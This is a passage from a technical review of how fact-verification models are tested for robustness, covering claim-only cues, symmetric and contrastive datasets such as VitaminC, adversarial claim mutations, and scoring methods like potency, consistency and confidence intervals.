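The choice of pairs also affects the size of the fall. Schuster and colleagues chose pairs whose originals NSMN had classified correctly, so its accuracy on those originals was 100%, not 81.8%, and its drop on matched material was about 41 points. Some drop was likely anyway, because some of the correct answers were lucky. The selection probably also favored claims with helpful cues, which become misleading when the evidence changes. Schuster and colleagues explain that they wanted to measure the drop on the new pairs, not to make the test harder for the best verifier. If they had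 chosen pairs that NSMN got wrong, its low score would have been no surprise. Selection can't fully explain the drop, because ESIM and BERT weren't used to choose the pairs and still fell by 25 and 28 points. However, verifiers trained on the same data tend to get the same claims right, so the selection may have affected their results too.

Some labels are also open to dispute. The evidence about the gang, as printed, mentions neither Cuba nor Williams's age, so strictly it doesn't support the claim that he moved from Cuba at 15. Another set pairs the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor with evidence that he is an American actor, and labels the claim "refuted". FEVER's rule on nationality would make it "not enough information", as with "Shakira is Canadian", so a verifier that had learned the rule would be marked wrong. Two people who checked 285 of the pairs agreed with the labels 94%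 of the time, so such errors could account for only a small part of the fall.

### Training a verifier to rely less on cues

A symmetric training set would have been too expensive to write, so Schuster and colleagues reweighted the existing FEVER training examples, giving each a weight of 1 + α, where α is zero or more. They chose the weights so that, among the examples containing a given phrase, no verdict has much more total weight than the others, and they penalized large weights. Claims that contain "did not" but aren't refuted therefore count for more.

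After re-weighting, refuted claims made up 35% of the total weight of claims containing "did not", down from 83%. If the refuted claims kept a weight of 1, the other claims with that phrase would need an average weight of about 9. A few unusual examples can therefore have a large influence on training.

Re-weighting raised BERT's score on the new pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% and ESIM's from 55.9% to 59.3%. On the FEVER development set, BERT lost 1.6 points and ESIM lost 4.8. Some loss is to be expected when a verifier stops using the cues, because they also work on the development set. But BERT's loss may have been due to chance. In the paper's code repository, Schuster and colleagues later reported averages over five training runs, in which BERT gained about four points on the new pairs and lost nothing on FEVER.

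A method called *product of experts* produced a larger gain. It trains the verifier alongside a claim-only model and multiplies their probabilities for each verdict. Suppose a claim contains "did not" and the claim-only model gives "refuted" a probability of 90%. If that verdict is correct, the combined answer is already good and the verifier learns little from the example, but if the correct verdict is "supported", the combined answer is badly wrong unless the verifier picks up the support in the evidence. After training, the verifier works alone. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports that this raised BERT's score on the symmetric test by 9.8 points. A related method, which gives less weight to examples that the claim-only model classifies easily, raised it by 7.5.

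Both methods require the researcher to know that the cues are in the claims. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) instead uses a small, weak model that receives both the claim and the evidence and is assumed to learn the easiest shortcuts. The weak model scored 69.4% on FEVER and 43.1% on the symmetric test. Training BERT against it raised BERT's symmetric score from 55.1% to 60.0%, but lowered its FEVER score from 85.6% to 82.0%. The gain was about half that from using a claim-only model, which suggests that it helps to know where the cues are.

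Models can also train directly on symmetric examples. Schuster and colleagues later released a larger set of 1,420 pairs, split into halves. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, trained on one half and tested on the other. Their symmetric scores aren't comparable with those from 2019 because the pairs are different.

| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
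|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| FEVER and symmetric pairs mixed | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| FEVER, then symmetric pairs | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| The same, with elastic weight consolidation | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

Training on the symmetric pairs last gave the best scores on such pairs but lowered BERT's FEVER score by eight points. Part of the drop may have come from BERT relying less on the cues. But the symmetric pairs include no claims with the verdict "not enough information", so BERT may also have become less likely to give that verdict. *Elastic weight consolidation* reduces such forgetting by penalizing changes to the parameters that matter most to performance on FEVER. It roughly halved the drop in RoBERTa's FEVER score.

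Thorne and Vlachos describe the gains from mixing the two datasets as modest, since about 700 pairs have little effect among FEVER's many training examples. The gains were modest for BERT, but mixing raised RoBERTa's score on the symmetric test by almost nine points without lowering its score on FEVER, a better trade-off than most purpose-built methods achieved.

### Writing claims that give less away

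Dataset builders can also try to prevent cues while people are writing the claims. Schulte and colleagues recommend looking for telltale patterns during annotation and asking writers to rephrase. They also recommend strictly limiting how many claims each person writes, so that no one's style dominates.

Jiang and colleagues knew about the cues in FEVER when they built HoVer. They kept a selection of the negated claims that needed two articles, and 60% of that selection contained no explicit negation word such as "not". A claim-only classifier still reached 63.7% on HoVer's development set, compared with 81.2% for BERT when it was given the correct evidence.

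The 63.7% on HoVer reflects weaker cues than the 61.7% on FEVER, because HoVer has two equally common verdicts and guessing already gives 50%. The claim-only classifier eliminated about 27% of the errors that guessing would make on HoVer, compared with 43% on FEVER. We can't attribute all of this improvement to the rule about negation words, because HoVer's claims also differ in length, source and number of facts. Avoiding "not" also offers little protection when "failed to" and "refused to" are equally good cues.

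Claim length may be a different cue in HoVer. In the training set, 72% of claims that need two articles are supported, compared with only 41% of claims that need four, which are much longer on average. A classifier could learn to associate short claims with "supported". That association would help little on the development set, where the verdicts are nearly balanced at every length. It might even explain why the claim-only classifier did worst on the shortest claims, scoring 57.5%.

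Another option is to avoid mutation. *AmbiFC* (2021) describes a dataset whose claims come from questions that people asked because they wanted information. Claim-only models scored 62.2% on it, barely better than the 60.5% they would get by always choosing the most common verdict. However, the builder can't decide in advance which changes of meaning the claims will test.

### VitaminC: the same claim with different evidence

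If the evidence changes and the claim doesn't, the claim has the same wording whether the correct verdict is "supported" or "refuted". Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay used Wikipedia's editing history to build their 2021 dataset, VitaminC, this way.

"Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence" collected about 200 million Wikipedia revisions, covering popular articles, articles linked from them, articles used in FEVER and pages about COVID-19. A classifier picked out about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact, and people confirmed that 107,056 of them did. For each of these, annotators wrote two claims where possible. The old sentence had to support the first claim and refute the second, and the new sentence had to do the reverse. If a clear contradiction was impossible, they used "not enough information" in place of "refuted".

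The claim that Prius sales exceeded five million came from a revision. Annotators tried not to copy exact figures and phrases from the evidence, because a verifier could otherwise answer "supported" whenever the claim shared enough words with it.

The real revisions produced 325,724 pairs of claim and evidence. Almost half of the claims in a sample of 100 were about quantities, so a good score on them is weaker evidence that a model can verify other kinds of fact. To broaden the dataset, annotators edited evidence from FEVER by hand and wrote new claims to match, as in the symmetric test. This added 163,180 pairs, mostly about names and other general facts.

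A claim-only classifier trained on the real revisions scored 50%, the same as always answering "supported", which is correct for about half the pairs. On the hand-edited pairs, it can't beat 50%, because each claim appears in one supported pair and one refuted pair.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay trained ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, on different combinations of data. MNLI is a large general dataset for natural language inference. Teams in a competition wrote the adversarial claims to defeat verifiers trained on FEVER. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims for which the verifier's verdict changed when the evidence changed.

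| Training data | FEVER | VitaminC, real revisions | Symmetric test | Adversarial claims | Verdict changed with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 95.1% | 54.8% | 81.2% | 62.0% | 55.5% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 95.6% | 55.9% | 85.7% | 64.0% | 61.9% |
| VitaminC | 74.6% | 86.2% | 90.2% | 71.4% | 84.1% |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 94.2% | 86.3% | 91.6% | 68.8% | 85.9% |

The verifier trained only on FEVER classified 95% of FEVER's claims correctly, but kept its verdict almost half the time when the evidence changed. Adding VitaminC to its training mostly fixed this and lowered its FEVER score by less than one point. Adding MNLI helped much less, so the gain didn't come simply from having more data. In a separate experiment with 100,000 training examples, scores on the symmetric and adversarial tests rose as VitaminC's share of the examples increased.

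The improvement on the symmetric test is partly due to familiarity, because annotators built some of VitaminC's training pairs in the same way as the test's pairs. Results on the adversarial claims are better evidence of a general improvement. Adding FEVER to VitaminC lowered the score on those claims by almost three points, perhaps because FEVER brought back some of the cues.

The researchers also tried GPT-3, with six examples in the prompt, on a handful of cases. It answered "false" to the claim that fewer than 90,000 people live in Beaverton, Oregon, although the evidence gave the population as 86,205. Given this evidence, it accepted only one claim about the city's population, which repeated the number exactly. These trials were too few to measure GPT-3's accuracy, and the model is now very old.

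### Edited evidence with the old verdict

Changing the evidence gives a fair test only if someone also updates the correct verdict. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, took 190 claims in each of four languages and used fact-checking articles as evidence, after GPT-4o-mini had removed sentences that gave away the conclusion. Shah then damaged the evidence in four ways, each applied to 40% or 70% of the sentences concerned:

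- deleting random sentences
- deleting the sentences most similar to the claim
- replacing sentences with unrelated ones
- changing details in the sentences most similar to the claim, which Shah calls a misleading edit

Misleading edits lowered accuracy the most. On English claims, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 80.0% with the undamaged evidence to 22.1% with the lighter edits and 16.8% with the heavier ones. Deleting the most relevant sentences reduced it only to 55.8% at the lighter setting.

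Shah interprets this as a serious weakness in the verifiers, but only "refuted" counted as correct, before and after the edits. If an edit turns evidence against a claim into evidence for it, the right verdict becomes "supported", and if it removes relevant sentences, the right verdict may be "not enough information". A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 100% in every condition. Llama may therefore have scored low because it followed the altered evidence, which is what VitaminC trains a verifier to do.

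The undamaged scores have a similar problem. According to the paper, they cover only claims labelled "refuted", but the published percentages match whole numbers of claims out of 190. For German, 70.5% would be 134 claims, but only 109 German claims have that label. The scores seem to be the share of all claims that the model called "refuted".

Shah also found large differences between languages. Llama scored 24.7% on Greek claims and 64.2% after GPT-4o-mini had translated them into English. Because of how the answers were scored, this shows that Llama answered "refuted" much more often after translation, but not how much better it became at judging the claims.

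### Claim-only baselines in 2026

Wording can predict verdicts even for unmutated claims. Usmanova and colleagues ran claim-only baselines on four datasets, whose claims come mostly from fact-checking sites, journalism or social media. Their simplest classifier learns a weight for each word and adds up the weights in a claim. The table gives macro F1, which averages F1 across verdicts so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

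| Dataset | Guessing | Word weights, claim only | Best system with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, claims from fact-checking sites | 23.3 | 37.1 | 48.2 |
| SciFact, scientific claims | 33.2 | 39.6 | 70.0 |
| ClimateCheck, social media posts | 32.8 | 59.5 | 32.0 |
| ClimateFEVER, climate claims | 21.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |

On ClimateCheck, a classifier based on word counts did far better than any system that searched for evidence, but only the classifier had trained on ClimateCheck's own verdicts. With the model and prompt unchanged, retrieved evidence still lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 53.9% with the claim alone to 34.5%, probably because the search often returned irrelevant scientific abstracts.

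Unreliable labels may also make the baselines look stronger. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 of the systems' errors, and both models attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels. The researchers recommend ignoring differences of less than about five points on these datasets.

A recent language model can score highly on claims alone without having learned cues from the dataset. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 81.0% of 63 AVeriTeC claims correctly without evidence and 87.3% with the evidence that annotators had chosen, a difference of only four claims. It had no labelled examples from the dataset, but fact-checkers had already published their findings on these claims, so it may have remembered some of the answers.

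When Opus received evidence from a simple keyword search, its accuracy fell to 38.1%. Some of those errors may have been reasonable, because "not enough information" is the right verdict when the search finds nothing useful, even if the dataset's label is "refuted". Pairing each claim with two opposing pieces of evidence, as in VitaminC, would show more clearly whether a model relies on memory or reads the evidence, since a model that relied on memory would give the same verdict both times and be wrong once.

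## When a mutated claim is a fair test, and how to score it

An error on a mutated claim counts against a verifier only if the claim is well formed and its label is right. The *correctness rate* of a test is the share of its mutated claims that are grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules of the task. For example, "She won two Olympic medals" is grammatical and may be correctly labelled, but it breaks FEVER's rules, which require a claim to name the people and things it is about because a system can't search for "she".

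Ambiguous claims are harder to spot. Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous examples they found in existing benchmarks by main cause. In 38%, the evidence was incomplete or only implied the answer. In 30%, the wording was vague or had several readings. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, and 10% on how precisely to read a number. Of the 344 disagreements between models and labels that they inspected, only 68 were plain mistakes by the model. That share is low partly because automated judges had already approved the model's reasoning in all 344.

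Even correct altered claims can be harder than the originals, for people as well as for models. Gardner and colleagues checked this by taking their own tests, leaving out whoever had written the examples. On film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the altered versions, while BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, the people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so part of the model's drop may come from harder questions.

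### How many altered claims come out right

In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues compared three ways of altering FEVER claims by program:

- *Hand-written rules.* They wrote 61 rules for the most common sentence patterns in the training claims. Nineteen keep the meaning, for example by turning "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X". The other 42 negate the claim, and 23 of those also reword it.
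- *Learned rules.* A method called SEARs looks for paraphrases that change a model's answer, then turns them into general replacement rules. Learning from NSMN's verdicts on 9,999 claims took over two months, and learning from 1,000 took about a day. They also tried rules that SEARs had learned from a sentiment classifier.
- *Dictionary paraphrase.* A program replaces nouns and adjectives with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, then translates the sentence into another language and back.

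The four best systems from the 2018 FEVER competition and two simpler baselines classified 1,000 claims from each method and 1,000 unmodified claims. A manual inspection of about 100 claims per method found a correctness rate of 97% for unmodified claims and 89.5% for the hand-written rules, but only 50% to 62.5% for the three sets of learned rules and 34% for dictionary paraphrase.

The hand-written rules failed mostly on sentences that their designers hadn't foreseen. For example, one rule changed "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" to "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". Another published rule changes "X was born in Y" to "X was never born" and reverses the verdict. But these claims are contraries, which means they can both be false. If the original is refuted because it names the wrong city, the rule incorrectly labels "X was never born" as supported.

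The learned rules often changed "a" to "the" or deleted "only". Such edits rarely affect whether a film review is favourable, but deleting "only" can reverse the verdict on a factual claim. This may be why the rules from the sentiment classifier had the lowest correctness rate of the three sets.

Dictionary paraphrase chose synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, made grammatical errors and replaced names with pronouns.

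### Potency and resilience

Thorne and colleagues proposed two scores that take the correctness rate into account. *Potency* measures how well a method of altering claims exposes errors, and *resilience* measures how well a system handles the altered claims. Let f(s, a) be the score of system s on claims from method a, and let c(a) be the method's correctness rate. In these experiments, f is the share of claims for which the system gives the right verdict and, unless that verdict is "not enough information", finds the right evidence.

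- Potency(a) = c(a) × the average of 1 − f(s, a) over all systems
- Resilience(s) = the sum of c(a) × f(s, a) over all methods, divided by the sum of c(a)

The systems failed on 65.64% of the claims produced by dictionary paraphrase, the highest error rate of any method. But the method's potency is the lowest, at 0.34 × 65.64% = 22.32%.

| Method | Error rate | Correctness rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
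| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| Unmodified claims | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| Learned rules, from 9,999 claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| Learned rules, from 1,000 claims | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
| Learned rules, from sentiment | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |
| Dictionary paraphrase | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

The other rows need to be compared with the row for unmodified claims. The systems already failed on nearly 45% of unmodified FEVER claims, so most of the potency of the hand-written rules isn't due to the rules themselves. Comparing each altered claim with its own original isolates the rules' effect better. Given the correct evidence, one of the baseline entailment models was right on 83.6% of the originals and 60.7% of the claims that the rules made from them.

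The weights affect resilience much less than potency. The most resilient system, a transformer model that came fourth in the competition, scored 58.66%, and NSMN, which came first, scored 51.09%. Without the weights, their averages would be 58.0% and 50.8%, and none of the six systems would change rank. The choice of methods probably matters more, since the three sets of learned rules carry 58% of the total weight.

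The transformer model's high resilience is also misleading. It mostly answered "not enough information" to the altered claims. That answer is correct for a third of the claims in a balanced test and requires no evidence. Thorne and Vlachos ran the same system on negated and reworded claims whose correct verdict was always "supported" or "refuted". Its accuracy fell from 69% on the original claims to 30%, while the other three leading systems scored between 44% and 53%.

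### Where the errors fall

Multiplying the error rate by the correctness rate gives the right answer only if errors are as common on correct claims as on faulty ones, and there is little reason to expect this. If half the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect verifier disagrees with all of the wrong ones. Its measured error rate is then 50% and the test's potency is 25%, although the verifier has made no mistakes.

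We can work out how far off the published figures might be. If a system fails on 60% of claims and 34% of claims are correct, its errors on correct claims could make up anything from 0% to 34% of the test, because the 66% of faulty claims could account for all of its failures. Doing this for each system and averaging gives the following limits:

| Method | Potency | Possible share of claims that are correct and misjudged |
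|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 56.5% | 52.7% to 63.2% |
| Unmodified claims | 43.5% | 41.8% to 44.8% |
| Learned rules, from 9,999 claims | 36.2% | 20.3% to 53.7% |
| Dictionary paraphrase | 22.3% | 3.2% to 34.0% |

If the correctness rates are accurate, the hand-written rules do better than unmodified claims and dictionary paraphrase does worse than both, however the errors are distributed. Whether the learned rules do better or worse than unmodified claims depends on an untested assumption about that distribution.

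Thorne and Vlachos had earlier defined potency in a way that avoids the problem. They remove the faulty claims, calculate the error rate on the rest, and then multiply it by the share of claims that passed. The result is the share of all submitted claims that are correct and misjudged, but someone has to check every claim. In their trial, they inspected 300 of 1,000 claims and accepted 270. Of the 30 they rejected, 21 were faulty because one rule used "it" for people. Correcting that rule would have raised the acceptance rate from 90% to 97%, the same as for unmodified claims.

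The organisers of a 2019 competition did check every claim. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, invited teams to submit up to 1,000 claims that would mislead other teams' systems. Dividing each team's potency by its correctness rate gives the average error rate:

| Source of the claims | Correctness rate | Potency | Error rate |
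|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 84.8% | 66.8% | 78.8% |
| CUNLP | 81.4% | 55.8% | 68.5% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 64.7% | 51.5% | 79.6% |
| Hand-written rules (organisers) | 82.3% | 49.7% | 60.3% |

NbAuzDrLqg's claims caused the highest error rate, but the team came third because over a third of its claims were faulty. Some of its vague or hedged statements broke the task's rules. In a full check, 82.3% of the claims produced with the organisers' hand-written rules were correct, compared with about 90% in the two earlier samples, though the rules may have changed slightly in between.

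### Checking claims part by part

Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the work for one kind of test, in which a language model rewords a false claim and the verifier should still answer "refuted". Researchers usually report a raw success rate, the share of reworded claims for which the verifier stops giving that answer. This rate includes cases where the verifier is right to change its answer. For example, a model reworded "Danger UXB is a desk" as "Danger UXB is a television series". The evidence described a 1979 British television series, so the new claim was true, but the raw rate counted the verifier's changed answer as a success for the rewording.

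AtomEval splits each claim into units, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers, such as dates, quantities and negations. "Marta Lind won two medals in 2016" has the subject "Marta Lind", the relation "won", the object "medals" and the modifiers "two" and "in 2016". An entailment model then checks whether every unit of the original follows from the reworded claim, with separate checks on numbers, dates and words such as "only". The valid success rate counts only the reworded claims that pass.

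The new claim may add details, because a more specific version of a refuted claim is still refuted.

Two experts judged 400 reworded claims for comparison with AtomEval, with a kappa of 0.84 before they settled their disagreements. The published accuracy figures imply that they considered 220 of the claims invalid. AtomEval agreed with them on 350 claims, accepted 40 invalid ones and rejected 10 valid ones. The splitting step seems useful, since AtomEval accepted 110 invalid claims without it. The step produced the right units for 376 of the 400 claims.

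Cen and colleagues had two language models reword 400 false FEVER claims in five styles each, then tested two verifiers on the claims they had originally judged correctly. These rates, calculated from the published counts, combine the five styles:

| Verifier | Model that reworded the claims | Raw success rate | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | GPT-4.1 | 27.4% | 17.6% |
| BERT | Mistral 7B | 52.6% | 10.3% |
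| Gemma 7B | GPT-4.1 | 17.1% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 5.0% |

BERT was nearly twice as vulnerable to Mistral's claims as to GPT-4.1's by the raw rate, but more vulnerable to GPT-4.1's by the valid rate. The two rates differed most for claims that Mistral had reworded by leaving out details, which had a raw rate of 78.4% with Gemma and a valid rate of 0.3%. Leaving out details makes a claim more general, so the evidence may no longer refute it.

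Of the raw successes, 76% were invalid. The valid rates may still be too high, because AtomEval was lenient in the comparison with experts. It also accepts some claims whose label is doubtful. In one case, the evidence dates the film *Reign Over Me* to 2007, and the reworded claim is that "insider reports have indicated" that it was made in 2010. Read literally, this claim is about what the reports indicated, and the evidence shows that such reports would be wrong, but not that nobody made them.

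### Scoring claims in groups

Accuracy is calculated by scoring each mutated claim separately. A tester can instead group each claim with its variants and give credit only when the verifier judges every claim in the group correctly. Gardner and colleagues introduced this score, called *consistency*, for contrast sets, which they made by editing test examples by hand. They recommend writing the edits without looking at any model's answers, so that the test doesn't target one model's quirks. For most of their datasets, writing the edits took one to three minutes per example.

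Consistency = groups with every answer right / all groups

Consistency is usually much lower than accuracy. Suppose a verifier is right on 80% of claims and each group has four variants. If its errors are independent, it would get all four right in about 41% of groups (0.8⁴). It would need about 95% accuracy to get all four right in 80% of groups.

Errors are rarely independent, though. With 80% accuracy on each variant, the verifier could get every variant right in anywhere from 20% to 80% of the groups, depending on whether its errors fall in different groups or in the same ones. If it never fails on the easy half of the groups and is right 60% of the time on the rest, its accuracy is still 80%, but its consistency is about 56%.

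Some of Gardner and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. The last column is a rough calculation from the accuracies and the average group size.

| Task | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, altered | Consistency | Consistency if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79% |
| Sentences about pairs of images (NLVR2) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% | 27% |
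| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% | 17% |
| Sentence structure (UD English) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 30% |

On BoolQ, whose groups have about five altered questions each, the errors were concentrated in certain groups. On the sentence-structure task, they were spread across groups. In that task, "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The model tended to give both sentences the same structure, so it often got one right and the other wrong.

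A verifier that ignores a verdict-changing mutation gives the original and mutated claims the same verdict. It can be right about one of them but never both, so it can have 50% accuracy and zero consistency. If the mutation preserves the verdict, ignoring it does no harm, and consistency equals accuracy. A score that mixes verdict-changing and verdict-preserving groups can therefore hide overstability.

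Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out which consistency scores are possible for pairs at a given accuracy. If a verifier answers a of the 2n claims in n pairs correctly, the number of fully correct pairs is at least a − n (or zero, if that is negative) and at most a/2, rounded down. A verifier with 8 right answers on 5 pairs must therefore have 3 or 4 fully correct pairs. Its two errors can be placed among the ten claims in 45 ways, and only 5 of these put both errors in the same pair. If the errors fell at random, we would expect 4 fully correct pairs 11% of the time and 3 the other 89%.

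*Relative consistency* is the probability that a verifier with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors would get no more pairs right than the verifier being tested. In one example with 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93%, while a model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has a relative consistency of only 37%. The second model is the better one to use, but its consistency is slightly below what its accuracy would give by chance.

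The calculation assumes that all claims are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is unrealistic. When some pairs are easier than others, errors cluster in the harder ones, which raises relative consistency even if the model has no special tendency to treat related claims alike.

Group scores also magnify the effect of faulty claims. If each label has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four labels in a group are right only 66% of the time. Even a perfect verifier would then have a consistency of 66%. A builder who plans to score groups therefore needs a higher share of correct labels than one who reports accuracy.

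### How much a small test can show

Suppose a verifier is right on 12 of 20 negated claims. Its score is 60%, but a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 39% to 78%. Such intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. This one uses Wilson's formula, where p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of claims and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

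| Right answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 240 of 400 | 55% to 65% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57% to 63% |

A more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to averages of many independent results, so it is unreliable for small tests. For 20 right answers out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against the familiar formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It also found that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the results, perform poorly, and that Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical methods are much more reliable.

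Results for single types of mutation are often based on very few claims. In the FEVER2.0 competition, no system gave both the right verdict and the right evidence for any of TMLab's paraphrased claims. But there were only nine of these claims, so the confidence interval for any one system's score runs from 0% to about 30%. Averaging over the eight systems doesn't increase the sample to 72 claims, because all eight were tested on the same nine.

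Results on mutations of the same original claim are not independent. In a test set of 100 items, made from five variants of each of 20 claims, a verifier that misreads the evidence for one claim may fail on all five of its variants. If ρ is the correlation between results within a group of m variants, N items estimate accuracy about as precisely as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items. With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 items are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. For a fixed number of items, using more originals with fewer variants of each would therefore give a more precise estimate of accuracy.

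Correctness rates have the same uncertainty. Thorne and colleagues found that 34% of about 100 dictionary paraphrases were correct, with an interval of roughly 26% to 44%. That uncertainty alone means the potency could be anywhere from 17% to 29%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but adding more claims to the test doesn't correct wrong labels. If a tenth of the labels in a two-verdict test are wrong, a verifier that is actually right 95% of the time will score about 86%, however many claims it judges.

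Comparing two verifiers on the same claims requires looking at the claims that only one of them gets right. Suppose one verifier is right on 12 of 20 claims, and the other is right on those 12 and three more. If the two were equally good, all three differences would still favour the same verifier a quarter of the time.

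## Which mutations language models fail on, and what training on them changes

*AdvERSEM* (Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein, 2025) applies eleven types of change to the same 20 claims. This allows a fairer comparison of how well models handle, for example, negations and added details than separate studies do, because each of those uses its own claims. The paper also tests whether training two models on mutated claims improves their scores.

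### Editing the meaning of a claim as a graph

AdvERSEM uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. The graph for "Marta Lind won two Olympic medals" has a node for winning, linked to Lind as the winner and to the medals as what she won. Most differences in grammar don't affect the graph, so "Marta Lind was the winner of two Olympic medals" has nearly the same one. AMR marks negation on a single node, which shows exactly what the negation applies to.

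GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, produces each mutated claim in four steps:

1. It converts the claim into a graph, following ten worked examples.
2. It edits the graph according to an instruction, such as to add a negation.
3. It turns the edited graph back into a sentence.
4. It compares the new sentence with the original and discards it if the two don't have the intended relation.

Dhole and colleagues designed 17 kinds of edit and kept the ten whose effect on the verdict they considered certain. For example, they left out changing "100" to "10" because the new claim may be true or false. Hedging, one of the ten, counts as two types because they used it both to keep the verdict and to reverse it.

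The test used 20 claims from the FEVER2.0 competition, with GPT-4o's sentences corrected by hand until each showed the intended change. Three claims contained a negation to remove, and the other 17 had one added, so the total is 200 mutated claims. The models received the evidence and had to answer "supports" or "refutes", with no examples in the prompt. The table shows their accuracy and illustrates each change with the claim about Lind.

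| Change | Example | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meant to keep the verdict* | | | | | |
| Added topic | In sport, Lind won two Olympic medals. | 90% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Added source | According to insiders, Lind won two Olympic medals. | 80% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Added event | Lind won two Olympic medals and then retired. | 90% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
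| Reversed structure | Lind is a winner of two Olympic medals. | 95% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Hedge | People don't doubt that Lind won two Olympic medals. | 90% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Shifted focus | Two Olympic medals went to Lind. | 90% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| *Meant to reverse the verdict* | | | | | |
| Negation with an adverb | Lind definitely did not win two Olympic medals. | 53% | 68% | 67% | 53% |
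| Added "not" | Lind did not win two Olympic medals. | 65% | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Removed "not" (3 claims) | Lind won two Olympic medals. | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| "Hardly" | Lind hardly won two Olympic medals. | 60% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Hedge | The public doubts that Lind won two Olympic medals. | 50% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

GPT-4o was right on 89% of the claims meant to keep their verdict and about 57% of those meant to reverse it. With two possible verdicts, 57% is barely better than guessing. But a model that ignored the edits and was right on 89% of the originals would score 11% on the reversed claims, so GPT-4o must have changed its verdict on many of them.

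The ranking within each group is much less certain. A score of 50% on 20 claims has a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 70%, and Gemini's lead over GPT-4o on claims with an added "not" comes from four claims.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones still have trouble with negation. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated their original answers when a question was negated. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation was a prefix, such as "un-", or the word "not".

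### Labels that the edits don't guarantee

Dhole and colleagues corrected the test by hand because GPT-4o's labels were unreliable. In a sample of mutated claims, people agreed with 23 of the 24 labels that kept the original verdict, but only 13 of the 33 that reversed it.

The filter in the fourth step is part of the cause. According to the paper, a claim that keeps its verdict must entail the original and be entailed by it. But with the prompt in the appendix, GPT-4o only checks whether the two sentences contradict each other. "Lind won two Olympic medals and then retired" passes that check, although the original claim doesn't entail it.

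For reversed verdicts, the filter requires the changed claim to contradict the original. It passed only about a tenth of the claims that GPT-4o had plainly negated, compared with 63% of the hedged claims. We would expect the opposite, since "Lind did not win" contradicts "Lind won", while "the public doubts that Lind won" does not.

Using a language model to filter edited claims can also remove the hardest tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes sentences edited to claim more than the originals, either by covering more cases (scope) or by making a stronger statement (strength). When asked whether the new sentence claimed more, a language model recognized 24.1% of the 957 scope edits and 8.8% of the 794 strength edits. An earlier version of the project kept an edit only if the model agreed that the new sentence claimed more. That filter rejected 12 out of 12 verified strength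 edits.

Hand correction doesn't solve AdvERSEM's problem with added details. Adding a detail to a supported claim makes it more specific, and the new claim can have any verdict. If the evidence doesn't cover Lind's retirement, the right verdict on the claim that she won two medals and then retired is "not enough information", which isn't an available answer. The test counts "supports" as correct, so a model gets credit for overlooking the unsupported part. GPT-4o's scores of 80% to 90% on added details therefore don't show that it checks details well.

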